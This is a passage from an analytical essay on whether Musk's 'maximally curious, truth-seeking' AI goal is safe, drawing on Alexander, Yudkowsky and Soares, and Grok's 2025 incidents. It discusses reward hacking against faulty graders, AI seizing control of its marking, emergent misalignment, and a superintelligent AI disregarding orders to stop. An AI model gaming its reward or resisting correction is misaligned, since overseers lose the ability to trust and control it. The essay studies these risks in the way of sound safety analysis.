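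In February 2026 Musk offered a different goal, telling Patel that xAI's mission implies maximising the "scope and scale of consciousness", where scale is the amount and scope is the number of types. For the moment this goal favours people. Musk told Kamath that a shrinking population is bad partly because fewer humans means less consciousness. But he expects humans to eventually have less than one percent of all intelligence. When Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AIs on Mars to carry on even if something happened to the humans, Musk said "Yeah", then added that he was very pro-human. Zvi concludes that Musk is pro-human in theory but is preparing the way for a future without humans.

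Much depends on whether machines can be conscious. Suppose they can, and that an AI could run a conscious mind on the 20 watts that a human brain uses. With civilisation's 2,500 watts per person, it could replace each person with

2,500 ÷ 20 = 125 minds

and increase the scale of consciousness 125 times. If only living brains can be conscious, the goal protects people much better, though the AI might still prefer to grow brains without bodies or homes. It could also get the answer wrong. An AI that mistakenly believed its machines were conscious would replace humanity with computers that felt nothing, and think that it had succeeded.

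Scope gives humans a little more protection, because human consciousness is one type among many and losing it would reduce the variety. But a few thousand people, or perhaps a few simulations, would be enough to represent it. Neither half of the goal distinguishes happy minds from miserable ones. A mind in constant pain is still conscious, and it could even count as an improvement if it added a new type of consciousness.

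### Asking for concern directly

In his July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk said that people should try to make sure that AI "cares about humanity" and wants them to be happy and prosper, according to a machine transcript on Cockatoo. He then named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important things for safety. If the aim is for AI to care about people, it is not obvious why a developer should pursue it indirectly, by making AI truth-seeking and curious.

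An AI whose final goal was for the people now alive to live well could not achieve it with an archive, a cathedral or a galaxy of conscious machines. The wording would still matter, because an AI that wanted "humanity" to be happy might drug everyone or replace them with people who were easier to please. Someone would also have to decide what living well means, which is one reason Musk gave in 2023 for leaving morality out. But leaving it out is also a decision, since an AI that values only knowledge ranks knowledge above people.

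His other reason was that teaching an AI good conduct also teaches it the opposite, as with Luigi and Waluigi. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives this some support. It found that open models that behaved better at the start tended to worsen more when trained to write insecure code. But models without training in good conduct also became misaligned. Betley and colleagues found that a model never trained as an assistant became misaligned at a higher rate than the version that was. When Wang and colleagues rewarded bad advice, reasoning models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it.

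Caring about people would give an AI a reason to seek the truth, but truth-seeking gives it no comparable reason to care about them. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to live has to find out whether the drug works, but a researcher who only wants to know whether it works can learn just as much if the patient dies.

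## Could a developer give an AI this drive?

Scott Alexander thought a maximally curious AI would be bad for people and that nobody could build one on purpose. On Astral Codex Ten, he recalled that around 2010, people who worried about AI debated which long-term goal was best, hoping a programmer could write it into a file called long_term_goal.txt. By 2023, he wrote, the discussion had moved on to how to make an AI do anything at all.

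### Different goals, same behaviour

Developers steer today's AIs largely by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. Alexander's argument has four steps:

1. A developer rewards an AI for actions that look curious. The developer sees the actions but not the goal behind them.
2. Several different goals would lead to the same actions in training, so they all earn the same reward.
3. Training therefore can't tell these goals apart, and the AI may end up with any of them.
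4. Once the AI can do things it could never do in training, the goals call for different actions.

He says many different goals could produce the rewarded behaviour, just as many different objects could cast the same shadow. One such goal led the AI in his example to explore Guatemala and later to empty the solar system so that it could be certain of everything in it.

| What the AI wants | What it does in training | What it might do as a superintelligence |
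|---|---|---|
| To understand how things work | Explores and experiments | Goes on exploring while it has more to learn |
| To be certain of every fact | Explores and experiments | Removes whatever it can't predict |
| High marks from its testers | Explores and experiments | Takes control of the marking |

As with the villages where singing and trust always occurred together, further observation can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behavior. The developer could give the AI power over a solar system and see what it did, which would be the equivalent of stopping the singing in one village. A simulated solar system would be safer, but it would settle the question only if the AI could not tell that it was simulated.

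Testing can still rule out goals that show themselves early, such as wanting only to watch static. The argument also doesn't show that the AI will probably end up with a bad goal. A language model is trained on text about many curious people, so it may be more likely to develop something like human curiosity than a wish to catalogue atoms. But the developer would be relying on that guess, and could find out it was wrong only after the AI had become too powerful to correct.

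### Investigating without curiosity

An AI might also explore simply because exploring is useful. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence need not feel curious at all. People tend to imagine either an AI that delights in discovery or one that never looks into anything. Yudkowsky and Soares describe another possibility, an AI that works out how much a piece of information would help it. The standard name for this is the value of information:

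value of information = expected result of the best decision with the information − expected result of the best decision without it

One of their imaginary AIs wants to make as many titanium cubes as possible. Suppose it can mine a hill that certainly holds 60 tonnes of titanium, or a valley that is equally likely to hold 100 tonnes or none. Without more information it chooses the hill and gets 60 tonnes. If it surveys the valley first, it can mine whichever site turns out better, and on average it gets

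½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 tonnes

The survey is worth 20 tonnes, so the AI will carry it out if that means giving up less than that. A second survey is worth nothing. A study of the songs people sing in the valley is also worth nothing, however much the AI could learn from them, because no song would change where it mines.

Human curiosity sometimes leads to discoveries that nobody could have calculated, as when someone digs up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could learn from past cases that odd patches are sometimes worth digging up, and set aside time for them. They think it could do this better than people, because human curiosity evolved long before science. Students who enjoy stories about Thor's anger, for example, often find the mathematics of lightning dull.

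The AI would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a person taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. They make a similar argument about boredom. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then turn all its other galaxies into cheesecakes made from the best recipe and never try another.

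If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI could pass every test of curiosity while seeking knowledge only because it served other goals, as a chess program protects its queen only to win. It would study people only as long as they affected its plans. They allow that a real drive to learn might develop. Language models may come to value useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and an AI rewarded for exploring early in training might acquire its own instincts about what to investigate. The two writers expect these instincts to differ from human curiosity, and suggest that the AI might later replace them with a more efficient calculation of what is useful to learn.

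That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own example. The titanium-cube AI refuses to become an AI that seeks happiness, because the change would mean fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would refuse to become one that learned only when learning served another goal, because it would then learn less. A developer who managed to make curiosity an AI's strongest final goal could therefore expect that goal to last, even if the developer came to dislike the result.

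### What xAI has asked of Grok

In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that aired on 20 October 2026, Musk said the most important principle of alignment is the greatest possible pursuit of truth, with curiosity about everything in the universe planted deep in the system, according to 虎嗅网's translation. But xAI's own descriptions of Grok put truth first. Its June 2026 safety framework describes the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI" (xAI, 2026). This omits curiosity and includes helpfulness, which plays no part in Musk's argument.

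The clearest record of what xAI wants from Grok is its system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before each user's message. xAI keeps a public collection of them on GitHub. It began publishing them in May 2025, after someone bypassed the company's review and changed Grok's prompt on X without authorisation (Neowin, 2025). *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes one instructing Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality".

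A prompt is a weak way to give an AI a goal. It is text that the model reads and the developer can rewrite in minutes, whereas training changes the model itself. When Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how xAI would keep Grok to its mission, Musk talked about true axioms, tests against physics and tools for looking inside the model, but he did not describe a way to train curiosity.

xAI has said more about measuring honesty. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* covering malicious use and loss of control. Its standard for releasing a model, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The threshold was also lax for a company whose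 founder thinks lying makes AI dangerous, since a model that lied 49 times out of 100 would have passed. In its next framework, in December, xAI classed a tendency to deceive users as a "concerning propensity". All of this concerns honesty, and an AI could be perfectly honest without being curious about anything.

### MechaHitler and Musk's opinions

Grok's behaviour in 2025 shows how hard it was for xAI to get even the honesty it asked for. In February, users who opened Grok 3's reasoning found an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he also patched what he called a "really terrible and bad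 failure" that month, after Grok told users that both men deserved the death penalty. In May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The worst episode began over the Independence Day weekend, when xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Grok then posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction on 8 July.

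The company then looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. It blamed three other lines, in an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human. Under these instructions, Grok went along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Willison noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the prompt history xAI had published.

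Another problem appeared with Grok 4, which came out the same week. When users asked for its view on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions because it was an AI, but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. As Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, xAI then told Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on such topics. This instruction addressed the searches but left open what Grok had been trying to achieve with them, which might have been to find the truth about its own views, to win the company's approval, or just to find something plausible to say.

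Yudkowsky and Soares think all this confirms that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He complained that the problem was in the underlying model rather than the prompt, and proposed to retrain it on cleaner data. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will work, because training an AI to seek truth does not reliably make it care about truth.

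These failures are weak evidence about a superintelligence. A chatbot that copies the tone of a thread may have no lasting goal that could go wrong, and a more capable model would be better at identifying what its developers meant. It might still pursue something else, but Grok's posts don't show whether it would. They are stronger evidence about the developers, who wrote three sentences of plain English and had to run experiments to find out what effect those sentences had. A goal that training has spread across billions of parameters would be much harder to check.

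Leaving a bias out of training does not guarantee a neutral AI either. *Grok Grok*, a discussion on LessWrong, calls it an alignment failure that xAI could not overcome habits Grok picked up from the internet. Another contributor guessed that xAI had not tried, because Musk assumed other companies had deliberately trained their models to be "woke" and that Grok would not be if xAI didn't do the same. Both explanations are speculation, but anyone who expects an AI to become curious once lies are removed from its training is making a similar assumption.

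### Correct answers marked wrong

At the launch of Grok 4, Musk called it a "super genius child" that would outsmart people, but in which "you can instill the right values", according to Tangermann, in *Elon Boasts of Grok’s Incredible Cognitive Power*. Fifteen months later, at an event for Tesla owners in Texas on 10 October 2026, he described something going wrong with how AI is taught, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026).

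Musk had been reading training traces, the reasoning that a new version of Grok wrote out while working on problems during reinforcement learning. Some of the problems were ambiguous, had no right answer, or came with a wrong official answer. When the grading program rejected a correct answer, Grok kept trying others until one passed. Musk thought it read like someone answering at gunpoint. He worried that a superintelligence might take revenge for long mistreatment, and said people should treat AI well.

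Grading Grok against official answers that are sometimes wrong affects what it learns. Suppose that two percent of the official answers to a million training questions are wrong. An AI that always gives the true answer scores 980,000 points, while one that always gives the answer the grader will accept scores the full million. The two give the same answers to 98 percent of the questions, so the developer can't tell them apart on those, and on the rest the training favours the AI without a drive for truth.

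Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI finds a way to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Eight months earlier, Patel had told Musk that an AI could pass a programming exercise by deleting the test. Developers could still catch such tricks, he said, but might not when the AI was designing rocket engines nobody else understood. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier".

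Physical testing is a good answer for engineering, and it would have helped with the wrong marks, because a test stand has no answer key. Patel replied that an AI can respect the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it has done. Musk conceded that people want more from an AI than a grasp of what is physically real, but said he thought that grasp was "a very big deal". His account in October shows the limits of physical testing, since Grok was still learning from a grading program that could be wrong. Many questions about people, including whether they are living well, will never be settled by a physical test.

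Rewarding an AI for real-world results would also be a poor way to teach it curiosity for its own sake. An AI rewarded for engines that work would learn to investigate engines because doing so leads to better ones. This is the value-of-information calculation again, and the AI might lose interest in anything that did not improve an engine. To teach it to want knowledge for its own sake, a developer would have to reward learning itself, using one of the curiosity formulas, with all their loopholes.

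Musk's other answer to Patel is more promising. He wants "debuggers", tools that trace an AI's mistake or deception to its origin, down to individual neurons if necessary, and he praised the work on looking inside models at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. A tool that could read an AI's goals would avoid Alexander's objection, because the developer would no longer have to infer those goals from behaviour. There is already some progress, such as OpenAI's discovery of a "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o. Musk compared the task to finding a line of code with one equals sign where there should be two, but a programmer can recognise that bug because the correct line is known. Nobody has written down what correct curiosity would look like inside a network, and an AI that pursued the wrong goal flawlessly would make no mistakes for a debugger to trace.

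### Whether trained values carry over

Alexander's argument would be much weaker if good behaviour in training usually carried over to new situations. Anthropic has tested this on older versions of Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

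According to 虎嗅网's summary of the Isaacson interview, Musk worries that a superintelligence could absorb the idea of conflict with humans from stories in which AI destroys them, and he wants to supply more constructive stories. The Anthropic results give his plan some support, since they suggest that stories can make a difference. They also suggest that explaining to an AI why knowledge matters might work better than rewarding it for each curious-looking act, as Alexander's imaginary developer does.

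A model that learns curiosity from stories and explanations will learn other things with it, because the curious characters in human writing also have friends, loyalties and scruples. An AI that took after them would not be maximally curious in the pure sense. That would be good for people, although their safety would then depend on its scruples.

Jack Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, whose field Musk hopes will supply his debuggers. The team thinks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over better than others, because Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. A developer who wanted to make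 a superintelligence curious would need that curiosity to survive a much larger change of circumstances than any in these experiments.

### Obedience first, or curiosity first

Every company faces this problem, and Alexander says it is no worse for xAI than for the others. He still thinks developers should begin with an AI that follows orders. Customers can use such an AI today, so its makers can fix its faults on ordinary tasks long before it becomes a superintelligence. He isn't sure how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. Musk has joked about the same difficulty, telling Patel that Tesla should probably limit the intelligence of its cars in case they got bored, because "You don't put Einstein in a car." Yet xAI wants to sell AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer, starting with work such as customer service. Such an AI would have to stick to dull tasks.

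An obedient AI could also help with alignment. Many researchers hope to have a slightly superhuman AI work on the problem before anyone builds a much stronger one. A curious AI might prefer to study something else, such as insects. It might also be as interested in how to ensure that future AIs are never aligned as in how to align them.

Alexander's main reason is that people can take an order back. If Musk builds an AI that obeys him, he can tell it to be maximally curious, and if it starts to vivisect people he can say "Stop!" If he makes curiosity its strongest goal from the start, the AI would treat his order to stop as just one more fact to consider. It would comply if that helped it learn, perhaps because Musk could still switch it off and end its learning. Otherwise it would carry on.

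Alexander shares some of Musk's unease about whose morality a developer would program. He thinks giving an AI exactly the values of San Francisco's professional class in 2023 could permanently end moral progress. He would eventually like an AI that could reason its way to better principles, as people did when they came to see slavery as wrong. But Musk is also choosing the AI's goal when he makes it curious, and he can't revise that choice later.

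Alexander gave little weight to Musk's fear that an AI trained to be Luigi could flip into Waluigi, its opposite. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it start praising Hitler as a result. He wrote this before the experiments on emergent misalignment, which give the fear somewhat more support. His other reply, that curiosity could flip too, still holds. An AI trained to be curious might come to love boring moon rocks and sterilise Earth to replace its "repulsively-interesting" cities with moon dust.

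The serious argument against obedience is that an obedient superintelligence gives enormous power to whoever commands it. Alexander hopes that many people will have AIs that follow different orders, leaving power about as divided as it is now. If that hope fails, obedience could be the more dangerous choice. Suppose a maximally curious AI has a 60 percent chance of turning out well for people. Suppose also that if an obedient AI told to be curious starts to go wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that people will notice and stop it in time. Its chance of turning out well is then

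0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

or 84 percent, provided that nobody misuses it. If there is a 20 percent chance that whoever gives the orders will use them to do something terrible, the figure falls to 0.84 × 0.8, or about 67 percent, which is still better than starting with curiosity. Above a 29 percent chance of misuse, curiosity becomes the safer choice. The numbers are invented, but Musk and Alexander disagree partly about the real ones.

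Musk would also dispute the chance of stopping the AI. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself, according to the transcript on Cockatoo. If he is right, the second 0.6 drops to zero once the AI is strong enough, and obedience no longer has any advantage. Obedience would still have helped earlier, when people could still stop the AI and watch what it did when told to be curious.
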